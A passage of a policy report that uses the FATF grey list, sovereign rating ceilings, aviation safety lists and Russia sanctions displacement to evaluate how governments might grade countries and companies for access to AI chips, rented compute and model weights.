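The country can respond throughout the review. It comments on the drafts, sees outside reviewers' comments on them, and meets the assessors in person at least nine weeks before FATF's members meet to vote on the report. It also makes an opening statement at the members' meeting. It has no veto, but it learns what the case against it is before anyone else acts on the report.

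### How it gets off

Vietnam's plan gave it two years to complete 17 actions (Nguyen, *Vietnam strives to be removed from money laundering grey list*). When a country has finished its plan, at least five reviewers visit, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are working and that ministers mean to keep them. Even Monaco, a rich microstate with strong reasons to hurry, spent 28 months on the list. It joined in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later it got a preliminary pass but still had to host the visit (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026), and it left on 30 October 2026.

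FATF decides by consensus. If neither the regional review group nor the full membership can agree about a country, its status doesn't change, so a listed country stays listed.

A country released from FATF monitoring can be listed again. FATF released Vietnam in February 2014 for "significant progress", then listed it again in June 2023. A stricter standard may partly explain the relisting, because since 2014 FATF has put more weight on results than on laws. In October 2026, FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). By then, Vietnam's two-year reform plan was more than a year late.

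### Who is on it now

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

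None of the five countries that the United States added to its chip controls in November 2026 is on the grey list, so using the list to grade countries for AI access would work as poorly as using credit ratings.

Most of the eighteen are poor or at war, and critics have long complained that the list punishes states for being weak. FATF (2024) announced in October that it would focus on its own members, high-income countries, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round of reviews. Haiti and South Sudan are still on the list partly because the change doesn't apply to earlier reviews.

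The treatment of the very poorest countries is less clear than the announcement implied. The announcement said they would be spared "unless the FATF agrees" that they pose a significant risk. But under the procedures, those above the $10 billion line are spared only if the reviewers agree that they don't pose one. Because every decision needs consensus, a single friendly government could protect a poor country under the announcement's wording, while a single hostile one could deny it the exemption under the procedures.

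The financial crime expert Tom Keatinge, quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wanted higher standards for the big financial centres alongside the relief for small ones. A chip regime could use a size threshold too, since a country that imports 200 advanced chips a year can't leak 20,000. But officials would have to check the import figures often, because smugglers would seek out countries below it. FATF rechecks its own threshold every year.

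### What listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. The main difficulty is that FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions put off investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 variables that might explain capital flows, such as exchange rates, growth forecasts and American interest rates. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select the variables that best predicted flows and those that best predicted listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression along with the listing itself, to compare countries in otherwise similar circumstances.

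The data covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, of which FATF had listed 28. Listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent.

The percentages are shares of quarterly GDP, not annual GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, the loss would be about $1.9 billion a quarter, not $7.6 billion.

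The estimate also depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as affected. It is 4.8 per cent with one quarter either side and 8.2 per cent with four. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Kida and Paetzold got similar figures when they added artificial cases resembling the real ones, but those cases add no new evidence about how real investors behave. In their simpler analysis of events, inflows recovered after the initial drop, so the fall may be partly an overreaction.

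In the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller effect. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same $100 billion economy. They asked a narrower question, because they tried to exclude anything banks had already done during the review. When they looked only for a sudden change at the date of publication, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

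Other studies have found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold describe two. Kudrle studied 38 tax havens and found no systematic effect on cross-border banking. Balakina and colleagues studied 126 countries and found that money left faster after a listing but inflows didn't change. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study, found mostly negative correlations from 2008 to 2015 and some positive ones later, but warned against treating any of them as the effect of the list.

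Listing probably reduces inflows to countries that depend on foreign banks, by an amount closer to the 2026 estimate than to the 2021 one. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade and capital, which have more foreign finance to lose.

### Why banks leave whole countries

Grey-listing damages a country because some banks decide that doing business there is no longer worth the effort, though FATF doesn't forbid it.

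A bank in Nairobi that wants to send dollars abroad normally needs an account at a large international bank, known as its correspondent. The correspondent has to check that the payments aren't criminal, and its regulator may fine it heavily if it misses something. When FATF lists a country, the correspondent's risk systems may automatically trigger more checks on every payment from there. Suppose the correspondent earns $200,000 a year in fees from a small country's banks, and the listing raises its spending on checks from $120,000 to $220,000. It then loses money on every bank in the country, including the careful ones, and its cheapest response is to drop them all, which bankers call de-risking.

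The business is also slow to return after the country leaves the list. Checks cost $120,000 again and the correspondent could make $80,000 a year, but if it has to spend $300,000 on vetting the banks again, it will need almost four years to earn that back. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40 to 70 per cent after a country left the list, and suggest that the cost of rebuilding these relationships is the reason.

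Payments show the same lopsided pattern. Collin and colleagues studied monthly payment messages and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, while the number they sent didn't consistently change. Foreign banks seem more willing to refuse new business than to end existing business.

AI suppliers make a similar calculation. A chip distributor that sells ten servers a year in a listed country may stop selling there rather than hire a lawyer to apply for licences. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 was close to de-risking. Officials who want a restriction to affect only suspicious buyers therefore have to make it cheap for suppliers to identify legitimate ones.

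### Whether reform follows

Listing seems to lead countries to change their laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that FATF's recommendations aren't binding and that its power comes from banks and investors, who see listed countries as risky and withdraw. Governments then reform to win them back. Morse found that bank inflows to listed countries fell by around 15 to 16 per cent, and that listing made countries more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing. The bank-flow estimate came from a small sample of 39 countries, ten of them listed, and later work has found that such estimates change depending on which countries are included and how listing is defined.

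Listing may still prompt reform even if its financial cost turns out to be small, because ministers respond to the cost they expect. Four months after Vietnam's second listing, its deputy prime minister called for "drastic measures" to get off the list within two years, according to VietnamPlus' *Drastic measures needed to remove Vietnam from money laundering grey list*.

It is much harder to show that the new laws stop any crime. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, as summarised by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they bear the economic costs but change little in practice. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities worldwide intercept between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit money. They add that these estimates ignore deterrence, since some criminals may give up or spend more on hiding their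 money. But when authorities intercept so little, it is hard to tell a country that has reduced money laundering from one that has only improved its paperwork.

FATF has tried to address this criticism. It counts only laws already in force, and it assesses the 11 outcomes using evidence such as investigations and confiscations. But a two-day visit is a weak test of whether police will keep investigating after the reviewers leave.

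Chips offer better evidence than money in one respect, because a server is a physical object with a serial number and at least two customs services should record it when it crosses a border. A plan for Malaysia could require its recorded server exports to China to be within 10 per cent of China's recorded server imports from Malaysia for two consecutive half-years. In 2024 and 2025 the Chinese figure was more than six times the Malaysian one. A new law would close that gap only if customs officers enforced it, though smugglers could still mislabel the servers on both sides of the border.

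### When the grader wants something else

FATF's members have their own interests, but dozens of governments have to agree. A government that grades others alone has fewer checks on it, as the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking shows.

The report places countries in Tier 1 if they meet the minimum standards in American law, Tier 2 if they fall short but are making significant efforts, and Tier 3 if they fall short and aren't making such efforts. A watch list sits between Tiers 2 and 3. Countries in Tier 3 can lose some American aid, although the president may waive the penalty.

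Malaysia fell to Tier 3 in 2014, while it was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration badly wanted. In June 2015 Congress passed a law that denied fast-track approval to trade deals with Tier 3 countries, and the next month the State Department moved Malaysia up to the watch list. Malaysia had convicted three traffickers in 2014, down from nine in 2013, and its police had recently found mass graves at suspected traffickers' camps near the Thai border.

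That August, Reuters reported that the department's trafficking analysts had disagreed with its diplomats about 17 countries and had prevailed on only three. Senior officials overruled the analysts on the other 14, including Malaysia. The department denied that trade had influenced the grades. That is hard to disprove for any single country, but the overall record suggests that the diplomats' other concerns strongly influenced the grades.

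Congress tied a major trade deal to Tier 3 to make the grade more frightening, but this also gave the administration a strong reason not to use it. The same could happen with AI, where a low grade might cost American companies billions of dollars in chip sales.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index shows that a published method doesn't solve this problem by itself. The index used a public scoring system to rank about 190 countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition after pressure from senior managers. As a result, China ranked 78th instead of 85th. When the data was changed, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied putting improper pressure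 on staff. Investigators also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, and the Bank ended the index in September 2021.

Outsiders could check the formula but not the answers staff entered into it. In both cases the public learned about the interference from leaks or a later investigation. If graders had to publish the analysts' recommended grade next to the final one, as Fitch does with its model result, senior officials could still overrule the analysts but would have to explain why. This would not correct a bias the analysts share, such as the home bias among rating agencies.

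### Five tests for an AI grading

The grey list and these two failures suggest five features that a fair grading would have. The table sets the American measures against them.

| | FATF grey list | January 2025 chip rule | June 2026 order on models | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, with numbers | Two broad criteria, no score | None | A risk "higher than normal", with no measure |
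| A named deficiency | Yes, action by action | None for individual countries | A suspected flaw in a model, none in any country | Diversion, but no particular missing control |
| An exit plan | Yes, with deadlines and a visit | No route into the top tier | None at first | No steps in the published reasons |
| A right of reply | Before the decision | No hearing for individual countries | None beforehand | Public comments, after the rule took effect |
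| Separation from trade talks | Partial, since many governments decide | Weak, since shared interests were a criterion | Little to bargain over at first, since all countries were treated alike | Weak, since penalties include import restrictions |

The June order differs from the other cases. RUSI reports that it followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. No foreign government could have fixed that, so giving countries an exit plan would have made no sense. A letter to the company should have named the deficiency and set a deadline.

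All five features are feasible for chips. A notice to Malaysia could include the gap in the customs figures, a request for a register of every re-exported server, and a date for a visit. Malaysia would get the evidence in advance and have a month to answer it. FATF's full year of observation would be too long while chips are leaking, even if imports were capped during that year.

Separating grading from trade talks is hardest, because the president is in charge of both. Congress could require the Bureau of Industry and Security to publish its analysts' grade before any negotiation begins, and could forbid officials from offering a better grade in return for investment. A president could still grant access to a country with a poor grade, but it would be clear that the decision was political.

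### The case for secret criteria

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If smugglers know that customs officers look closely at orders of more than 50 servers, they will order 49. Evidence about a smuggling ring may come from an informant or an intercepted call, and showing it to a foreign ministry could expose the source, especially if somebody in that ministry is taking bribes. If officials published a threshold for models, hostile governments might also learn which capabilities worry Washington most.

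The US government has already taken this approach with models. According to RUSI, an executive order issued ten days before the June order set up a voluntary scheme for officials to see certain new models before anyone else, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published law.

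Most of these reasons apply to methods of detection and particular pieces of evidence, not to the standard a country has to meet. A government can announce that it expects customs figures to match within 10 per cent without revealing which shipments its agents are following. FATF publishes its standards in great detail, and money launderers have no doubt read them, but they still find it harder to use a bank that really checks its customers.

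When the decisive evidence is secret, someone independent can examine it on the country's behalf. Since 2009, the United Nations Security Council has had an independent ombudsperson who reviews requests for removal from people on its al-Qaida sanctions list and recommends whether to grant them. Some governments have agreed to share confidential information with that office. A retired judge with a security clearance could do the same for countries. The judge could tell Singapore, for example, that the evidence concerned three trading companies and not its data centres, which would be enough for Singapore to know where to send its inspectors.

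## Grading the country or grading the company

If the evidence against Singapore concerned three trading companies, officials who could identify those companies could restrict them and leave the country's banks alone. A country grade doesn't require officials to identify specific companies, and it covers even new ones, but it treats a careful bank the same as a smuggler. Officials can also grade a company's ultimate parent, the data centre that will hold the chips, or a single order.

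| What carries the grade | What the grader must know | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Country | How well its authorities control exports, and what its government might do with the chips | A smuggler in a well-graded country |
| Company | Its owners, customers and record | A new company with no record to check |
| Ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the ownership chain is based | A locally owned company that resells chips |
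| Data centre | Which chips are on site, how well staff guard them and who rents them | Chips that never reach the site |
| Order | The quantity, the buyer and the stated use | Anything that changes after delivery |

Country grades save officials work, but good companies in badly graded countries bear much of the cost.

### What a country ceiling does to good companies

Rating agencies seldom rate a company above its home government, a practice known as the country ceiling. When they downgrade a government, they often downgrade its strongest companies too, even if nothing in those companies' business has changed.

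In *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017) measured how this affects investment. They compared 73 companies rated at or above their government's level just before a government downgrade with companies rated below their government. They matched the companies on country, year, size, debt, cash flow, foreign sales and ties to the state.

The capped companies cut investment from 26.6 to 17.7 per cent of their capital in the year of the downgrade, a fall of 8.9 percentage points. The other companies cut it by 2.6 points. Corrected for remaining differences between the groups, the estimated effect of the ceiling was also 8.9 points.

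The capped companies were the stronger ones, so one would expect them to do better in a crisis. Gillum (2017), in a digest of the study, adds that their bond yields rose by 0.61 percentage points more within six months. When governments had budget trouble but kept their ratings, no gap appeared between the groups, which suggests that the downgrade caused the harm. With only 73 companies, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence that the capped companies also borrowed less is weaker.

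Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found a similar pattern among banks. Those at the ceiling cut lending and raised their loan charges more than similar banks below it. They did the same to foreign borrowers, so weak demand at home can't fully explain it.

Agencies adopted the ceiling because a government in trouble may block foreign payments or interfere with contracts. Zelezetskii (2026), in *Sovereign Risk Ceilings*, argues that the ceiling overstates this danger, citing Moody's data on emerging markets in which over three quarters of rated companies and local governments did not default in the four-year periods around government debt crises. Up to a quarter did, however, which is too many for a lender to ignore. Zelezetskii's better argument is that country risk reaches companies through separate channels, such as currency controls, expropriation or a state-owned customer that stops paying,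 and that few companies are exposed to all of them.

The same reasoning helps decide when a ceiling makes sense for AI. A government can force any company on its territory, even an honest one, to hand over chips or model weights. Weak customs checks don't affect every company, because a bank that keeps its servers in its own building isn't leaking chips. A ceiling is therefore easier to defend for model weights in a police state than for chips in Singapore.

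As Zelezetskii points out, a ceiling also gives borrowers less reason to pay for better safeguards if no safeguard can lift their rating.

### How much a good record should count

Suppose 2 per cent of chip buyers in a low-risk country would divert their chips, compared with 20 per cent in a high-risk one. An audit fails 80 per cent of the diverters and 10 per cent of the honest buyers.

Among 1,000 buyers in the high-risk country, 40 of the 200 diverters would pass, along with 720 of the 800 honest buyers. A company that passed would have a 5.3 per cent chance of being a diverter, about a quarter of the original risk but still more than twice the risk of an unaudited buyer in the low-risk country.

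A second audit would cut the risk to 1.2 per cent if it were independent of the first. If both auditors relied on the same paperwork, the second audit would reduce the risk much less. Together, the two audits would also wrongly fail 152 of the 800 honest buyers. A company's own record can outweigh its country's grade, but one clean audit may not be enough.

### Two ways of grading airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades foreign safety regulators. According to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page, the program "focuses on a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers". It examines eight elements of oversight, including a country's aviation laws, the qualifications of its technical staff and how it resolves safety problems. Countries that meet international standards are in Category 1, and those that don't are in Category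 2.

In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) explains that Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add any. U.S. airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names. These limits applied to every Mexican airline, whatever its safety record, until September 2023. Shepardson reported for Reuters that U.S. airlines gained market share in the meantime.

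Such a freeze is gentler than a ban, but its effect on an airline depends on when the airline arrived rather than how safe it is. A weak airline that already flies to Houston can continue under closer supervision, while a safe newcomer can't start.

The European Union can ban a single airline or all of a country's airlines. In June 2026 its Air Safety List banned 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate regulators and 22 from Russia. The other six were banned for their own failings. One was Air Express Algeria, whose ban did not extend to other Algerian airlines.

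The list also allows exceptions to a country grade. Suleiman (2026) notes in *These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe* that the ban on Angolan airlines exempts two of them. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly to Europe, but only with particular aircraft.

The American grade catches poor oversight before it leads to an accident, but it wrongly restricts safe airlines whose regulator is weak. It isn't designed to catch unsafe airlines whose regulator is competent, so the FAA has to find those through its separate supervision of foreign airlines. The European list can catch them, but only with evidence about each one.

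Europe wrongly restricts some safe airlines too. If it bans an airline because of a weak regulator, the airline's home country must fix the regulator before the airline can leave the list, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023). Kyrgyz airlines were banned from 2006 until June 2026. ch-aviation (2026) reports that Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get the ban lifted. A ban on individual airlines would have given it less reason to do so. But under the country-wide ban, any safe airline that existed throughout would have been banned for twenty years.

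A country grade may still be necessary because even a careful data centre company couldn't protect its chips from its own government. The Commission says Russia seized and re-registered more than 500 leased Western aircraft after invading Ukraine. A Russian airline's good record would have done little to protect the aircraft's owners.

Inspecting airlines is easier than inspecting chip buyers. An aircraft that flies to Europe keeps landing where European inspectors can examine it, but a server may never leave the building where its owner installs it. A new company can also start buying chips much faster than a new airline can start flying.

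One European exception would also work well for chips. A banned airline may sell tickets for flights that an approved airline operates with its own aircraft and crew. Similarly, a company in a restricted country could rent computing power from an approved data centre without holding any chips.

### When trade moves to a neighbour

Listing a country can also push the unwanted trade into nearby countries, an effect known as displacement. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, looked for this after Western countries sanctioned Russia in 2022. They used monthly data on exports of more than 5,000 product groups from 2017 to 2022 and made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, Russia or its neighbours against the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against other goods. A general boom in Kazakhstan couldn't explain the results, because it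 would have raised imports of unsanctioned goods too.

Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU and Britain to Russia fell by about 80 per cent more than those of other goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in a customs union with Russia, rose by about 30 per cent more than those of other goods, and these countries sent more sanctioned goods on to Russia. Georgia, which borders Russia but is outside the union, had no comparable rise, while Armenia did despite not bordering Russia. Weak customs checks therefore seem to matter more than distance.

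Most of the lost trade did not reappear as exports to the three countries. Between March and December 2022, the EU, Britain and the United States exported an extra $4.3 billion of sanctioned goods to these countries, less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. Computers were an exception. In one customs category, EU and British exports to the three countries rose from $28 million to $143 million, while exports to Russia fell by only $49 million. The new routes seem to have opened within days of the sanctions, then taken several months to grow.

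Some of the extra computers may have stayed in the three countries, and several earlier studies of other sanctions found no such rerouting. But AI servers are probably more like those computers than like the average sanctioned product, because they are also valuable for their size.

A similar test for AI chips could compare exports to an unlisted country, such as India, before and after the November 2026 rule. Suppose exports of AI servers to India rose by 60 per cent and those of ordinary servers by 20 per cent, while the figures for the rest of the world were 25 and 15 per cent. AI servers would have outpaced ordinary ones by 40 points in India and 10 elsewhere, and the 30-point difference would need explaining. If new routes formed as quickly as they did around Russia, signs of them could appear in trade data for early 2027.

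Even 30 points wouldn't prove smuggling, because an honest cloud company might build in India instead of Malaysia. Inspectors would have to check whether the extra servers were running in Indian data centres. A mismatch between Indian and Chinese customs records would be further evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz found a mismatch for Malaysia in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, but the data cover 2024 and 2025, so they can't show where trade went after the listing. Customs categories that mix AI servers with ordinary ones would also make the comparison less precise.

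### Softening a country grade

A headquarters test avoids some displacement because it applies to buyers wherever they operate. It covers companies that a location-based grade would miss, such as the Chinese AI firms operating in Malaysia that Quartz (2026) describes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the test also makes more work for exporters, who can't rely on the buyer's location alone.

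But a headquarters test still grades by country, using the parent company's country instead of the host's. That makes sense if the worry is that the parent's government will compel the parent to share chips or data. The test doesn't help against a locally owned trader that resells servers, and it wrongly restricts a Chinese retailer's Thai branch that only wants to forecast demand.

The exclusion for American-owned buyers in the five listed countries also depends on the parent company's address, which is weak evidence of who has access to a server room in Johor.

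The exclusion also resembles the exceptions to country ceilings in finance. Zelezetskii found only five ratings above the home government's between 2016 and 2026, all for borrowers with offshore structures or international business. Purely domestic projects couldn't meet the conditions, however sound they were. A Singaporean bank is in the same position, since better security wouldn't give it an American parent company.

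Validating a data centre provides more direct evidence, because auditors examine the place where the chips are. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2025 rule was meant to give access to those "willing to abide by" security measures. A small buyer may be willing but unable to afford them. Suppose audits, staff vetting and reports cost $3 million a year and a chip costs $30,000. A cloud company with 40,000 chips would spend 0.25 per cent of the chips' purchase price on these measures each year, while a university with 200 chips would spend 50 per cent.

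Small users could share the cost by renting from one validated data centre. They would then depend on its owner, which might well be an American cloud company, as Harithas expected under the 2025 rule.

Naming approved partners is faster because officials need to examine only the organisations they name. The Commerce Department did this two weeks after the June 2026 order. An approval list restricts safe organisations that officials haven't considered, while a blacklist gives access to dangerous ones they have missed. Approval lists are therefore better for model weights, where access given by mistake can't be undone, and blacklists are better for online use, where officials can correct a mistake within days.

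### What checks on chips can verify

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a chip registry in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and companies would report every transfer of the chip, from the factory to its destruction. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield thought reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start with.

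A registry contains only what companies report, so inspectors would have to compare it with the chips in the racks. Random checks work well when many chips are missing. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's inspectors reportedly catalogued only 86,000 of 136,000 processors. An inspector who asked to see ten of those processors, chosen at random from a registry, would have had about a 1 per cent chance of finding all ten. If only 1 per cent of the chips had been missing, the inspector would have needed to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that any were missing.

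Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less would put the chip within roughly 200 kilometres of the computer. A late answer might only mean a slow network, and no answer might mean the chip was switched off. It would also be hard to tell whether a chip was in Singapore or in Johor, just across the strait, which would matter if the two places had different grades.

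Neither the registry nor the location check would reveal who was using a chip. A server could be where its licence required while a Chinese company rented it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines both methods with identity checks on customers.

Officials would depend mainly on the data centre's operator to learn what customers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of operators' billing and usage records as feasible now. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperate, and nobody has tested it systematically against users who try to disguise their work. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so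 they couldn't help enforce the November 2026 rule in its first years.

### Access by joining

Belfield also proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, in which a country would gain access by joining and following the rules. It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and help check compliance. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country that failed could try again after fixing the problem.

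The agreement would need few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the most important steps in making advanced chips. Belfield expects other governments to join because they would want to keep their access to chips and wouldn't want frontier AI developed elsewhere without supervision. The registry and random audits would come first, followed by security features in the chips. Members would refuse chips to countries outside the agreement only in the last phase.

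Membership would solve one problem with the 2025 tiers, which gave countries no way to reach the top one. Poland could have met the stated conditions and asked for an assessment. China could apply too, though Belfield accepts that it might see the agreement as hostile. Other countries might resent a division between those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it, a complaint critics already make about the nuclear treaty.

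The agreement would still grade countries. A careful company in a country that refused to join couldn't import many chips, just as a strong company can't easily get a higher credit rating than its government. A country could also supervise its AI developers well but its ports badly, so the safeguards would have to cover both. Belfield relied on assessments from 2024 or earlier that few chips were being diverted, but the Malaysian customs figures and the Megaspeed affair have since cast doubt on those assessments.

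Members would also need a worldwide licence requirement like the 2025 rule's. Otherwise, buyers could go through a country that had never joined. Agreeing on inspections might take even longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but governments didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

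## Which grading errors cost most

Registries and inspections would give officials better evidence, but officials would still have to decide about countries they weren't sure of. They would restrict some safe countries and trust some unsafe ones. How strict they should be depends on which mistake does more damage.

### When to restrict a country

Let p be the probability that a country is unsafe, H the harm if officials wrongly trust it, and B the benefit lost if they wrongly restrict it. Trusting the country has an expected cost of p × H, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Restricting is cheaper when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

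Restrict when p > B / (B + H)

If the two errors do equal damage, the cut-off for restricting a country is a 50 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If wrongly trusting a country does nine times as much damage as wrongly restricting one (H = 9B), the cut-off falls to 10 per cent. At 99 times as much, it falls to 1 per cent, so officials would restrict a country that was 98 per cent likely to be safe.

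Only the ratio of H to B matters, so officials don't have to estimate either in dollars. The rule also lets critics work out the ratio a decision implies and ask whether it is reasonable. For example, an official who restricts a country while seeing only a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe is acting as if H were at least 19 times B.

Economists who build early-warning models of financial crises face the same choice. Their models track indicators such as the growth of bank lending and raise an alarm when one passes a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer crises but causes more false alarms. One common method is to pick the threshold with the lowest loss:

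Loss = θ × share of crises missed + (1 − θ) × share of calm periods flagged

The user chooses θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ puts more weight on missed crises. The main difference from grading countries is that a central bank eventually finds out which crises its model missed.

### When few countries are unsafe

Suppose 10 of 190 countries are unsafe, and a test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It flags 26 countries, of which 8 are unsafe and 18 are safe. A flagged country therefore has only a 31 per cent chance of being unsafe, although the test sounds fairly accurate. Of the 164 countries it doesn't flag, 2 are unsafe, or 1.2 per cent.

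Whether officials should follow this test depends on the costs. The table shows the total cost of three policies, in multiples of B.

| Policy | H = B | H = 9B | H = 99B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every country | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| Restrict the 26 flagged countries | 20 | 36 | 216 |
| Restrict every country | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The test is worth following only if H is between 2.25 and 81 times B. Below that range, its 18 false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents. Above it, missing two countries does so much harm that restricting every country would be better.

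When a missed country is nine times as bad as a false alarm (H = 9B), the test's two kinds of error do the same total harm, because there are nine false alarms for every missed country. In the economists' formula, this case corresponds to a θ of one third. Setting θ at 0.9 because of the nine-to-one ratio in harm would ignore the fact that safe countries outnumber unsafe ones by 18 to 1.

### A cut-off for each channel

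H is larger when a mistake is harder to undo, so it should be largest for model weights, then chips, then rented computing power, then online use. The ratios below are assumptions that follow this order.

| Channel | Assumed H | Cut-off | Flagged country (31%) | Unflagged country (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 99B | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Chips | 9B | 10% | Restrict | Allow |
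| Rented computing power | 4B | 20% | Restrict | Allow |
| Online use | B | 50% | Allow | Allow |

If officials gave each country one grade that opened or closed all four channels, they would get some decisions wrong. If they used the cut-off for chips, for example, they would deny flagged countries online use they should have and send weights to countries that should not get them. A single cut-off misgrades, for each channel, every country whose risk lies between it and the right cut-off for that channel. It would do no harm only if no country's risk fell between 1 and 50 per cent, and the dispute over Singapore suggests that some countries' risk does.

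A single list can avoid part of this problem by setting different terms for each channel, as the 2025 rule did when it denied weights to the middle tier but did not restrict online use. But a single list works only if countries rank in the same order of risk for every channel. Arda, with secure data centres and a small customs service, is probably safer than Belan for weights but riskier for chips, so any single ranking of the two would be wrong for one of those channels.

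Giving each of 190 countries four grades would require 760 decisions from an agency that is already short of staff, and exporters would make more mistakes. This argument for simplicity is persuasive for countries whose four grades would agree, such as Norway or North Korea, and for small countries where nobody plans to send weights or build a large data centre. It is much weaker for the few dozen countries that account for most of the trade.

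### One hub can outweigh many small countries

So far every country has counted equally. Now suppose that one of the ten unsafe countries is a trading hub that leaks 100,000 chips a year, while the other nine leak 1,000 each, and that the test misses two of the ten. If it misses two of the small countries, it still catches the countries responsible for 98 per cent of the leaked chips. If it misses the hub and one small country, it catches those responsible for only 7 per cent.

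Known cases of smuggling are about as lopsided. Epoch AI listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 covering chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases accounted for nearly nine tenths of that total, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the value of Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips at about $1.7 billion, more than 120 times as much. C4ADS counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned, so the small shipments it found are almost certainly a fraction of the total.

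A hub also has more honest buyers, so B and H both grow with the volume of trade. If they grow at the same rate, the cut-off stays where it was, and officials have no reason to be stricter with hubs because of volume alone. Volume is a better reason to spend more on finding out how risky a hub is, because a mistake there has large consequences whether the grade is too strict or too lenient.

### What wrongly trusting countries has cost

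Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 13 times what the 2025 rule would have allotted a middle-tier country over three years, and roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

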